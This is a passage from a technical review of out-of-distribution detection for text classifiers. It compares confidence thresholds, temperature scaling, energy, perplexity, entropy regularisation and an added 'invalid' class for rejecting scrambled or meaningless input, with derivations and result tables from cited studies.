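| Focal loss | 0.05 | 80.4% | 60.3% | 56.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.09 | 81.5% | 59.2% | 57.0% |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that calibration does not improve the response to invalid text, but their test can't show whether calibration helps to detect it. They measured agreement, which depends only on which label has the highest probability, while thresholding depends on how high that probability is. A method could halve the confidence on every invalid text and leave agreement unchanged.

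Temperature scaling divides all scores by the same positive number, which never changes which score is largest, so agreement should be identical with and without it. In the table, agreement differs by up to 1.5 points. Something other than temperature scaling must have caused this, perhaps a separate training run or a different set of altered texts. Most of the differences for label smoothing and focal loss are no larger, so they may not be effects of those methods either.

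For classifiers with two labels, mathematics settles whether temperature scaling can help. Let d be the difference between the larger and the smaller score. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the larger exponential gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

A text with a larger d has higher confidence at every temperature T, so changing T doesn't change the ranking of texts or the AUROC. Every threshold on the original confidence therefore has an equivalent on the scaled confidence that rejects exactly the same texts. With T = 3.21, for example, a threshold of 0.99 becomes 0.807.

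The one practical benefit of scaling is a finer threshold search. Without scaling, steps of 0.001 give only about ten thresholds between 0.99 and 1, whereas after scaling about 190 steps cover the same texts.

Calibration can get much worse without changing how well confidence separates valid from invalid text. On SST-2, temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.05 to 0.24. Because SST-2 has only two labels, scaling kept the inputs in the same order of confidence, so it cannot have changed that separation.

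With three labels, temperature scaling can change how texts rank by confidence. Suppose one text has scores of 3, 0 and 0 and another has 10, 8 and 0. Their confidences are 0.91 and 0.88 without scaling, but 0.56 and 0.63 with T = 3.21. Scaling could therefore help or harm the detection of invalid text on MNLI and SNLI. Gupta and colleagues report thresholding only with scaling, so the effect of scaling on these two datasets is unknown.

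### Confidence far from the training data

A theorem about neural networks may seem to explain why they are so confident about nonsense. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks that use the function max(0, t) between layers, known as ReLU. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score of label k is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

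z_k = v_k · x + a_k

If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where the scores are α(v_k · x) + a_k. The gap between the score of the label with the largest v_k · x and the other scores then grows linearly with α. With scores of 2α + 1 and α + 3, for example, the difference is α − 2, so confidence is 0.95 at α = 5 and 0.9997 at α = 10.

Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every direction x, confidence in some label approaches 1 as α grows. The proof requires only that no two labels have the same v_k in a region, which is very likely to hold for any normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, since a large enough α offsets any fixed T. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the scores fade with distance from the training examples, so the probabilities become nearly equal far away.

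In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) point out that entropy must approach zero as confidence approaches 1, so a threshold on entropy fails too. They trained a small ReLU network to separate two clusters of points in a plane and to give equal probabilities to outliers placed close around the clusters. The network still gave high confidence to many points farther out. Networks with the sigmoid function, whose output never exceeds 1, had a milder form of the same problem.

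The theorem does not apply to BERT-type classifiers because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images either, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, each with a fixed vector, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so no text corresponds to multiplying an input by a million. RoBERTa also rescales its internal vectors at every layer, which keeps the final scores bounded. It can still be highly confident within these bounds, but the theorem does not imply that it will be.

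Scrambled text consists of familiar words, so the network may represent it much like the training data. If so, measuring distance from the training data won't reliably catch it.

### Energy and distance

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa-base to sort news headlines into seven categories. They then compared eight scores for detecting out-of-distribution text, all of which work on an already trained classifier and need no examples of such text.

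One of them, energy, recovers information that the softmax discards. It is computed from

ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

where a low value suggests a foreign input. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give 4.07, while −6, −9 and −10 give −5.93, although the softmax turns both sets into the same probabilities. Another score, based on nearest neighbours, ignores the labels. It takes the vector that RoBERTa computes for a text and measures its distance to the closest vectors from the training set.

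Baran and colleagues made meaningless headlines by pooling the words of all headlines in a category and redistributing them at random, keeping each headline's word count. They did this for the seven training categories and for ten others. The table shows the AUROC for three of the scores.

| Input to be rejected | Highest probability | Energy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from other categories | 74.2% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
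| Yelp business reviews | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Text in other languages | 95.1% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Scrambled headlines, training categories | 59.0% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| Scrambled headlines, other categories | 80.5% | 84.9% | 88.7% |

Nearest neighbours is the best of the eight scores at detecting scrambled headlines from the training categories, but it ranks a scrambled headline as more unusual than a real one only about two times in three. The other seven have an AUROC between 50.6% and 60.7%, where 50% is chance. Six of the eight exceed 95% on text in other languages, so a high average over many kinds of invalid text can hide near-chance performance on scrambled text.

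Scrambling headlines from other categories made them somewhat easier to detect, raising the AUROC by six to nine points for the three scores in the table. But a scrambled headline from a training category still contains words typical of that category. Baran and colleagues conclude that the classifier treats its input much like an unordered collection of words. This may be reasonable for topic classification, since a jumble of sports words does suggest a sports headline, but it makes the jumble hard to reject.

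### Two newer scores

Methods published in 2026 improve on these scores, but their tests leave out meaningless text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of distance scores that average a text's token vectors. In its example, normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while foreign texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the average can't separate them. AP-OOD instead learns weighted averages of the token vectors.

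On a network that summarises BBC news, AP-OOD lowered the share of out-of-domain texts wrongly accepted from 27.8% to 4.7%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary texts. The out-of-domain texts came from other news outlets, Reddit and chat conversations. The improvement was smaller on translation, where they included legal, medical and religious texts and film subtitles. The best earlier method for the input text wrongly accepted 80.3% of them, and AP-OOD accepted 75.3%. The only classifier in the main comparisons sorts recordings of machines rather than text. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that many plausible kinds of out-of-domain input remain untested.

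AP-OOD might do better on scrambled text than a plain average, but its design doesn't guarantee this. Its weighted averages don't depend on the order of the token vectors, so any sensitivity to word order has to come from the encoder that computes those vectors, as it does for the nearest-neighbour score.

HolUE is a score for classifiers that may encounter unknown classes. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) adapted it from face recognition in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*. It combines whether a text lies near a boundary between classes with how uncertain the network is about the text's position. The second component could in principle respond to garbled input, but the experiments used documents by unknown authors, requests outside a system's range and articles on unseen topics.

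The HolUE results also use a different measure, the prediction rejection ratio, which describes how quickly a system's results improve when it discards the most doubtful inputs first. Random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1. On requests to a virtual assistant, HolUE scored 0.73 when the system accepted 10% of unknown requests, compared with 0.52 for the best alternative. When the system accepted 50%, the scores were 0.60 and 0.59. These scores measure how well HolUE predicts a system's mistakes, not how much invalid text it would catch.

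### Perplexity from a language model

A language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, so word order affects its output directly. Perplexity summarises how badly it predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ_t ln p(token t | earlier tokens))

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. A filter can reject texts with high perplexity before they reach the classifier. The filter needs no invalid examples for training, but it requires running a second network.

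Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) provide the most encouraging evidence in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*. They studied programs that mark school essays and found them insensitive in the same way as other classifiers. After a quarter of the words were removed from the essays, a BERT-based marker kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human markers. To catch shuffled essays and computer-generated gibberish, they measured perplexity with GPT-2 and flagged unusual values. They report that their detectors were more than 90% accurate in most cases. However, the essays average 150 to 650 words, and the news headlines average ten. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it varies more by chance in short texts, and the result may not hold for single sentences.

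Perplexity can also reject text that the classifier handles well. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, GPT-2 perplexity outperformed RoBERTa's confidence on 11 of 12 pairs of datasets that differed mainly in subject or style. With film reviews as the ordinary text, perplexity detected Yelp reviews with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 57.5% for confidence. But RoBERTa labels those Yelp reviews as accurately as film reviews, so rejecting them would only do harm. On news articles from unseen categories, which have no correct label, perplexity scored 60.2% and confidence 78.9%.

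Perplexity almost completely fails to detect repetitive text. Its AUROC was 19.6% when "and true is true" was added five times to the premise of MNLI pairs. A value so far below 50% means that GPT-2 usually gave the padded text a lower perplexity than normal text, because each repetition is easy to predict from the previous one. For the same reason, perplexity might miss text made by the Repeat transformation, which overwrites half of the tokens with a single one.

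*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* also includes a detector trained on examples of the altered text. It is a simple logistic regression classifier that uses only which words occur in a text. Trained on 80% of the test data and tested on the rest, it detected the padded premises with an AUROC of 100%. It reached 98.4% on pairs with a misspelled word in the premise, where perplexity scored 43.9% and confidence 57.7%. However, such a detector could not catch a shuffled text, because it contains the same words as the original.

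## What does penalising confident outputs change?

A threshold would catch more invalid text if training made the classifier less confident about such text. Researchers use the name "entropy regularisation" for two training methods that add a term to the loss to reward high entropy. The confidence penalty applies this term to valid examples, while entropy regularisation in the narrower sense applies it to invalid ones. Only the latter is intended to reduce confidence on invalid text.

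### Penalising confidence on valid text

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested the confidence penalty as a remedy for overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. For each training example, the network minimises

−ln p_y − β × H(p)

where p_y is the probability of the correct label, H(p) is the entropy of the output and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty lowered the error rate on handwritten digits from 1.28% to 1.17% and the perplexity of a language model from 78.4 to 74.7. It also improved speech recognition, but did nothing for a translation system that already used dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. All of these tests used ordinary input.

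The penalty in effect puts a ceiling on confidence. With three labels, the loss on an example is lowest when

p_y × ln(2p_y / (1 − p_y)) = 1/β

which gives a p_y of 0.9999 for β = 0.1 and 0.68 for β = 1. The ceiling is the same for every training example, so the penalty changes the scale of confidence without marking any kind of text as doubtful. Confidence on nonsense may still fall as a side effect, but this helps a threshold only if it falls further than confidence on valid text.

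Fine-tuning still produces the overconfidence that Pereyra and colleagues wanted to counter. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that language models assigned higher probabilities to their own output with each pass over the fine-tuning data, often while its quality fell.

### Telling the classifier where to be uncertain

In *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019) show that the effect of the entropy term depends heavily on which texts it is applied to. They trained a small convolutional network to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 kinds, then tested whether its confidence could be used to detect requests of other kinds. The versions below differ in the text on which training rewarded high entropy.

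| Text with the entropy term | AUROC, unsupported requests | Accuracy, supported requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| Unlabelled mix, 98% of it supported requests | 93.5% | 89.8% |
| Supported requests with about half the words replaced at random | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| Artificial requests from a generator network | 95.4% | 93.3% |

The unlabelled mix contains 10,000 supported requests and only 250 unsupported ones, so using it is close to applying a confidence penalty. It lowered accuracy by almost three points and barely improved detection. The artificial requests improved detection more, without lowering accuracy. They came from a generator that Zheng and colleagues trained to produce requests that resembled real ones but whose intent a second classifier could not identify.

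On data from Bixby, Samsung's assistant, Zheng and colleagues applied the entropy term to unlabelled user logs, and the AUROC for unsupported requests fell from 72.7% to 33.7%. The classifier was now usually more confident about requests it couldn't handle than about those it could. On a separate test of small talk and nonsense from real users, the logs raised the AUROC from 88.4% to 92.8%, while random word replacement raised it to 96.3% and artificial requests to 98.5%. This second test comes closest to covering invalid text, but its results don't separate the nonsense from the small talk.

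### The objective and its sign

For invalid text, Feng and colleagues fine-tune the network to maximise

Σ ln p_y over valid examples + λ × Σ H(p) over invalid examples

Penalising confident outputs means minimising cross-entropy minus λ times entropy. Gupta and colleagues printed a plus sign in their loss, but they must have subtracted the entropy too, because their classifiers became less certain about invalid text.

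Sign errors are common with this term. Sinha and colleagues print a formula with a minimum where there should be a maximum. Pereyra and colleagues have a variant that penalises an output only if its entropy is below a set value, and their formula for it also has the wrong sign. Anyone who implements the method from a printed formula can catch such an error by checking that entropy on invalid text rises during training.

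### Why the entropy term is weak when confidence is high

Outlier Exposure also aims for equal probabilities, but it minimises their cross-entropy with the output:

C = −(1/K) × (ln p_1 + … + ln p_K)

C and the entropy H push the network towards equal probabilities with different strengths, as their gradients with respect to the scores z show.

Raising the score z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other probability p_k at the rate p_i × p_k. Substituting these rates into the derivative of H gives

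∂H/∂z_i = p_i × (−ln p_i − H)

For C, the softmax formula gives ln p_k = z_k − ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). C is therefore the logarithm of the summed exponentials minus the average score. The first part has the derivative p_i and the second 1/K, so

∂C/∂z_i = p_i − 1/K

The output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.112. The entropy gradient for the top score is 0.98 × (0.020 − 0.112) = −0.09, so lowering that score raises the entropy, but slowly. The gradient of C for the same score is 0.98 − 0.33 = 0.65, about seven times as large in magnitude. The table gives the size of both gradients for other outputs.

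| Output | Push from entropy | Push from equal-probability target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

The entropy term and the equal-probability target give almost equal pushes at moderate confidence. The push from the entropy term peaks at a confidence of about 0.77 and falls to zero as confidence approaches 1, so the texts that most need correcting get the smallest push. RoBERTa's average confidence on invalid film reviews was 99.13%. At that confidence, with two labels, the push is 0.04 from the entropy term and 0.49 from the equal-probability target.

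Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, describe the same difference for valid examples. The confidence penalty and label smoothing both measure how far the output is from equal probabilities, but label smoothing penalises very uneven outputs far more, so it has a stronger effect at the same weight. When they tuned the weights separately, the difference in performance mostly disappeared. On French–English translation, label smoothing raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 35.2 to 37.5, and the confidence penalty raised it to 37.4. A larger weight may help the entropy term on invalid text too, but it scales every correction by the same factor, so the most confident errors still get the smallest corrections. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tried the equal-probability target on their invalid texts.

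The entropy term can work despite being weak because the opposing gradients from valid examples can also be small. Once the classifier gives the correct label of a valid pair a probability of 0.98, the cross-entropy gradient for that label's score is only 0.02. With the weight of 0.1 used by Gupta and colleagues, the entropy gradient from an invalid pair with the same confidence is 0.009, which is smaller but of a similar order.

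Feng and colleagues gave the entropy term a weight of just 0.001 for their text tasks, but this hardly changed the size of its training steps. They used a separate copy of Adam for the term, and this training procedure divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying the term by a constant.

### Fine-tuning on reduced inputs

Feng and colleagues made their invalid examples with input reduction, their method of deleting unimportant words. They reduced every training example, kept all of its shortest versions and fine-tuned the networks with the entropy term. Then they ran input reduction again on validation data to see how many words it left. Besides SQuAD and SNLI, they tested on VQA, a task that involves answering questions about pictures.

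| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words left before | Words left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4% | 78.0% | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| SNLI | 85.7% | 85.7% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| VQA | 61.6% | 61.5% | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Accuracy on normal input hardly changed, and the networks needed more words to keep their predictions. One SQuAD question reads "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Before fine-tuning, the network gave the same answer to the single word "did" as to the full question, with a confidence of 0.91. Afterwards, the shortest version that kept the answer was "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. The SNLI hypothesis that had shrunk to "dancing" now shrank to "two man dancing". These words show why the hypothesis contradicts the premise, which describes a man and a woman.

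People also found the new reduced texts easier. Their score rose from 31.7 to 51.6 out of 100 on SQuAD and from 40.6% to 51.9% on VQA. On SNLI, their accuracy rose by only 4.7 points for entailment and 3.3 for contradiction, and it fell by 2.2 points for neutral pairs.

As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned networks on inputs shortened by random word deletion to the same length as those from input reduction. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced texts. Evidently, training for high entropy helped only on fragments for which the network still gave its old answer. But the test favours such fragments, because input reduction produced both the training and the test fragments.

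The number of words left is also a poor measure of how well a threshold would work. Input reduction stops when the predicted label changes, whatever the confidence. A network that gave "dancing" probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would score the same as one that gave its top label 0.98, as long as the top label stayed the same.

### Agreement after entropy regularisation

Gupta and colleagues applied the entropy term to their own invalid texts. To make these, they took a random half of the training set and altered each example with every transformation that suited the task. For tasks with two texts, this can produce nine invalid versions of each chosen example, or 4.5 for every valid example in the full training set. They then trained their already fine-tuned classifier for three more epochs (passes over the data). They tried weights between 0.01 and 5 for the entropy term, found that large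 ones reduced accuracy on valid text, and chose 0.1 for all datasets.

Penalising confident outputs reduced agreement on invalid text to 35% on average, compared with the ordinary RoBERTa classifier's average of 72% on MNLI. It also significantly reduced confidence on invalid text.

If the 35% agreement is an average over all five datasets, it is below the 43% that random guessing would give, because three of the datasets have two labels and the other two have three. It would be close to chance if every dataset had three labels. Agreement can fall below chance when the classifier gives most invalid texts the same label. For example, if 60% of the original predictions are "paraphrase" and 40% are "not paraphrase", and the classifier labels every altered pair "not paraphrase", agreement is 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

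Sinha and colleagues tried much the same remedy, and their results suggest that this does happen. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI while maximising entropy on one scrambled version of each pair. The share of test pairs with at least one scrambled version that RoBERTa labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and it was between 32.8% and 33.4% on all seven test sets. Random guessing would have left it near 100%. A share close to one third fits a classifier that gives nearly all scrambled pairs the same label, which is correct for about a third of them.

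Sinha and colleagues see room for improvement because the share didn't approach zero. But a classifier that must choose one of three labels could reach zero only by avoiding the correct label on every scrambled version, and to do that it would have to identify the correct label. A classifier that has no information about the label and always gives the same answer should score about one third.

Accuracy on normal MNLI pairs rose from 90.5% to 90.8% in the experiment. On the two hardest parts of ANLI, where RoBERTa was already below chance, accuracy fell from 27.1% to 25.8% and from 26.8% to 24.3%.

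Gupta and colleagues did see accuracy on MNLI fall from 87.3% to 86.1%. They report the same 86.1% for the regularised classifier with a threshold, so part of the loss may come from valid pairs that the threshold rejected. The larger share of invalid examples may also have contributed. *BootOOD* (2025), a paper on images, warns that a classifier's ordinary accuracy can suffer when it must also accommodate a wide variety of outliers. When Gupta and colleagues used many examples from the gradient-based transformations, the classifier sometimes stopped learning and gave every input the same label. Using fewer of these examples solved the problem.

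### Keywords without context, and other training texts

*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2021) lowers confidence on text that has lost its context. It first selects as keywords the words that get the most attention from a trained classifier, ten times as many as there are classes. It then removes each of the other words from the training texts with a probability of 0.9. "Love this monitor with a big screen" might become just "monitor" and "screen". The network learns to give all classes equal probability on what remains. Moon and colleagues call this "masked entropy regularization", but their formula is the equal-probability target, so it does not have the weak gradient of the entropy term. A second term trains the network to predict hidden keywords from the surrounding words.

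They tested the method on Amazon product reviews, with a quarter of 50 product classes for training and the rest as foreign input.

| Training of BERT | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 84.7% |
| Equal probabilities for keywords alone | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| Guessing hidden keywords | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| Both | 85.5% | 85.2% |

Training the classifier to assign equal probabilities when it saw only keywords improved detection by two points, or by one point when Moon and colleagues chose the keywords at random. They say this training term didn't harm accuracy because it acts only on unrealistic sentences. Their training fragments look much like the output of Gupta and colleagues' Drop transformation, which also keeps the most influential words. But they tested detection only on well-formed texts, so the results don't show whether the classifier would reject the fragments.

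A classifier can also learn where to be uncertain from well-formed text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to give every class equal probability on sentences from Wikipedia, then tested them on other out-of-distribution text. The AUROC for detecting such text rose from 61.6% to 89.3% for a classifier of film reviews, from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup posts and from 82.1% to 99.3% for questions. They chose the weight of the added training term so that it had a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses large language models to write the out-of-distribution examples, so they don't have to be collected.

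### Why the method still needs a threshold

If a classifier trained this way assigns a scrambled pair the probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, it still returns the first label. A program that reads only the label cannot distinguish this answer from a confident one. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detection methods on images of plant diseases, uses the highest softmax probability to detect foreign input after Outlier Exposure.

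Gupta and colleagues therefore put a threshold on the regularised classifier, choosing it as they had for the ordinary one. It caught 89% to 99% of invalid texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 29% to 58% without the entropy term. The threshold worked better because training with the entropy term had moved the scores of valid and invalid texts apart.

A confidence threshold still cannot distinguish nonsense from ambiguous valid text. Suppose the classifier gives a valid pair probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.48 for neutral and 0.47 for contradiction. A threshold of 0.5 rejects this pair along with the scrambled ones. With three labels, a threshold on entropy can help, because the ambiguous pair has an entropy of 0.86, whereas equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10. With two labels, a perfectly mixed film review and a meaningless string should both get 0.5 and 0.5, so no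 threshold on the output can separate them.

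## How does an added invalid class learn to reject?

An extra "invalid" label can separate two inputs that a classifier with two labels would score identically. A perfectly mixed film review might get 0.49 for "positive", 0.49 for "negative" and 0.02 for "invalid", while a meaningless string might get 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The classifier has to learn this difference from examples of invalid text.

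### The training recipe

As they did for entropy regularisation, Gupta and colleagues started from their fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers and altered a random half of the training set with every suitable transformation. This time they labelled the altered texts K+1, "invalid", added them to the full training set and continued training with ordinary cross-entropy.

MNLI, SNLI and QQP get the full 4.5 invalid examples for every valid one. SST-2 gets only 3.5, because CopySort and CopyOne need two texts, and MRPC gets 4, because it has no translation examples.

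RoBERTa-base computes each label's score from 768 numbers that represent the text, using one weight per number and a constant. The new label therefore adds 769 parameters to a network of 125 million. Training also adjusts the other parameters, so the network can learn to represent scrambled text differently from normal text.

Cross-entropy corrects confident mistakes much more strongly than the entropy term does. Its gradient for each score is the label's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Suppose a scrambled pair gets 0.96 for entailment, 0.01 for neutral, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.02 for "invalid". Cross-entropy lowers the entailment score with a strength of 0.96 and raises the "invalid" score with a strength of 0.98. At a similar confidence, the weighted entropy term pushes with a strength of only 0.009. Valid examples lower the "invalid"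 score, but only in proportion to the probability the model gave "invalid".

The length of the extra training is unclear. In their appendix, Gupta and colleagues report two more epochs for both methods that use invalid examples. Elsewhere they report three more for entropy regularisation, and where they discuss training times they report three epochs for all models. Training with the extra label took an average of 18 hours on SNLI, 14 hours on MNLI, 11 hours on QQP, 1.5 hours on SST-2 and 13 minutes on MRPC. With 4.5 invalid examples per valid one, an epoch has 5.5 times as many examples as in ordinary fine-tuning.

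Training with too many gradient-based examples sometimes made the classifier predict a single class for every input. Gupta and colleagues don't explain why or say which class it was. To avoid the collapse, they tried making these examples from 50%, 40% or 30% of the training set. Imbalance may have contributed, since a classifier that always predicts "invalid" is right on 82% of a mixture with 4.5 invalid examples per valid one. But word-order examples add just as much to the imbalance, so imbalance alone doesn't explain why the gradient-based ones caused the collapse.

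### Two ways to read the output

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a classifier with an extra class estimates. With ideal training, the output for "invalid" is the probability that the input is invalid, and the output for each valid label k is

p_k = P(valid | x) × P(k | x, valid)

For example, a classifier might give a text probabilities of 0.48, 0.09 and 0.03 for the three valid labels and 0.40 for "invalid". Dividing the first three by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which are the label probabilities if the text is valid.

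The simplest way to read the output is to take the label with the highest probability. Gupta and colleagues chose thresholds only for the other two methods, so they presumably did this. The rule still has an implicit threshold, which depends on how clear the text is. Let m be the probability of the best valid label if the text is valid. "Invalid" wins when its probability exceeds

m / (1 + m)

The invalid label's probability must exceed 0.49 for the classifier to reject a clear text with m = 0.95, but only 0.29 for an ambiguous one with m = 0.40. If the classifier gives three valid labels 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22 and the invalid label 0.31, it rejects the text despite giving it a 69% chance of being valid. Taking the top label gives the most correct answers overall, which is the best result if all mistakes are equally bad, but in a real system some may be worse than others.

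A classifier can instead reject a text when the probability of "invalid" reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise assign the most probable valid label. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, use their "abstention class" this way and set the threshold according to how much risk the application can accept. The user can then control the trade-off between missing invalid texts and wrongly rejecting valid ones, but has to choose the threshold, usually with held-out examples.

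A classifier can also reject an input when its highest valid-label probability falls below a threshold. Like the top-label rule, this takes ambiguity into account. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared this threshold with one on the extra class, using five combinations of image datasets. When set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the two thresholds wrongly accepted 19.6% and 19.3% of outliers on average, so the choice made little difference in these tests.

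### Correcting for how common invalid text is

An "invalid" output of 0.90 should mean that 90% of such texts are invalid, but this holds only for the mixture of texts used in training. If invalid text is rarer in use, the true share is lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the correction from Bayes' theorem: multiply each label's probability by its new rate divided by its old rate, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. For "invalid", it is easier to work with odds, where a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p):

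corrected odds = output odds × (odds of invalid text in use / odds of invalid text in training)

With all nine transformations, the odds that a training text is invalid are 4.5. If 2% of the texts the classifier receives in use are invalid, the odds in use are 2/98, or 0.0204. An output of 0.90 for the invalid class has odds of 9, so the corrected odds are 9 × 0.0204 / 4.5 = 0.041, a probability of about 0.04.

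Counting gives the same result. Suppose there are 1,000 valid and 4,500 invalid training examples, and 10 of the valid ones and 90 of the invalid ones get an output of 0.90. That is 1% of the valid examples and 2% of the invalid ones. If 200 of 10,000 texts in use are invalid, the same percentages give 98 valid texts and 4 invalid ones with that output.

| Output for "invalid" | Corrected, 2% invalid in use | 10% invalid | 50% invalid |
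|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

If 2% of incoming texts are invalid, the classifier's "invalid" probability must reach 0.9955 before a text is more likely to be invalid than valid. Correcting for how common invalid text is matters most to someone who takes the top label or interprets the output as a probability. The correction never changes which of two texts has the higher "invalid" probability, as long as the valid labels keep their relative rates. A user who sets a threshold for a particular false-rejection rate doesn't need the correction, because that rate doesn't depend on how common invalid text is.

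The formula assumes that the classifier is calibrated on its training mixture. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) adds that the class rates implicit in a model's outputs can differ from the proportions in its training data. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the correction leaves an error in the logarithm of the odds unchanged, so if the output odds are three times too high, the corrected odds are too. In the table, an overconfident classifier that gives 0.999 instead of 0.99 raises the corrected probability from 0.31 to 0.82.

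The formula also assumes that only the rate has changed, and that the valid and invalid texts in use still resemble those in training. This is doubtful for invalid text, because users may send random keystrokes or badly scanned pages, which none of the nine transformations imitates.

A developer can build the correction into the classifier by adding a constant to the score of "invalid". If 2% of the text is invalid (odds of 0.0204) and the training odds were 4.5, the constant is ln(0.0204 / 4.5), or about −5.4. Sharma, Yu and colleagues (2020) use the same idea for image recognition in *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts*. Each of their networks handles some of the classes and puts all other images in a reject class. This class would be far larger than the rest, so the researchers train on only a sample of it and then raise its score by the logarithm of the undersampling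 ratio.

A classifier can also miss invalid input because the extra class has too few training examples. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected requests to a digital assistant that covered 150 intents, along with requests that the assistant did not support. They trained BERT with a 151st label for unsupported requests. With 100 unsupported and 15,000 supported training requests, BERT caught only 40.3% of the unsupported test requests. With 250 unsupported training requests, it caught 59.2%, while accuracy on supported requests fell only from 96.9% to 96.7%.

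The additional examples may have helped by being more varied. But Larson and colleagues also halved the number of supported requests, which changed the ratio without adding unsupported ones. Each of the seven classifiers then caught a larger share of the unsupported requests, although BERT's share rose by only 0.6 points. Unsupported requests made up 18% of the test and less than 1% of the original training data. If a classifier were calibrated to that training data, an "unsupported" output of 0.03 would therefore correspond to a probability of about one half in the test.

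### A separate detector

Instead of adding a label, a developer can train a separate classifier with only the labels "valid" and "invalid" and run it first. Texts that pass go to the original classifier, which needs no further training. A valid text that passes gets the same label as before, so accuracy on valid texts can fall only if the new classifier wrongly rejects some of them. The developer can retrain the new classifier for other kinds of nonsense without changing the original. However, two networks of the same size need about twice the memory of one, and every accepted text has to go through both.

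Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideal detector and an ideal extra class would give the same probability that an input is invalid, so any difference in practice must come from how well the networks learn. They compared the two designs on images, along with a third in which the detector is a yes-or-no output added to the classifier's network. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The table shows the share of outliers wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets.

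| Design | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detector | 23.5% (95.2%) | 32.5% (77.2%) |
| Detector output in the same network | 19.6% (95.3%) | 31.9% (77.4%) |
| Extra class | 18.8% (95.2%) | 31.1% (77.6%) |

Sharing a network helped detection on CIFAR-10, made little difference to it on CIFAR-100, and did not harm accuracy on either. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that the two tasks benefit from each other because both depend on a good internal representation of the images.

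Results on text are mixed. Larson and colleagues tested a separate detector trained on 250 unsupported requests. To avoid a severe imbalance between supported and unsupported examples, they either used only 1,000 supported requests or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as unsupported examples.

| BERT, 250 unsupported requests | Accuracy, supported requests | Unsupported requests caught |
|---|---|---|
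| Extra class | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Separate detector, 1,000 supported requests | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate detector, with Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

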